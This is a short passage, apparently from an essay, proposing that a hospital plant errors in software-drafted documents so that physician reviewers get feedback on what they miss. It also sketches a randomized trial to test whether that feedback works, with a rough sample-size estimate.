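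A doctor can't learn much from her override record unless someone tells her which decisions were wrong. Airport screeners get this kind of feedback from software that occasionally inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and immediately shows them whether they missed it. A hospital could similarly plant errors in a few drafts, as long as the software reliably blocked those drafts from reaching a patient or pharmacy.

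The hospital could also test whether the feedback works by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. If physicians start by catching about a third of the errors, as they did with the patient messages, and feedback raises that to half, the hospital would need about 130 faulty drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four planted errors per physician, that would require about 65 physicians across both groups, plus somewhat more because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar.
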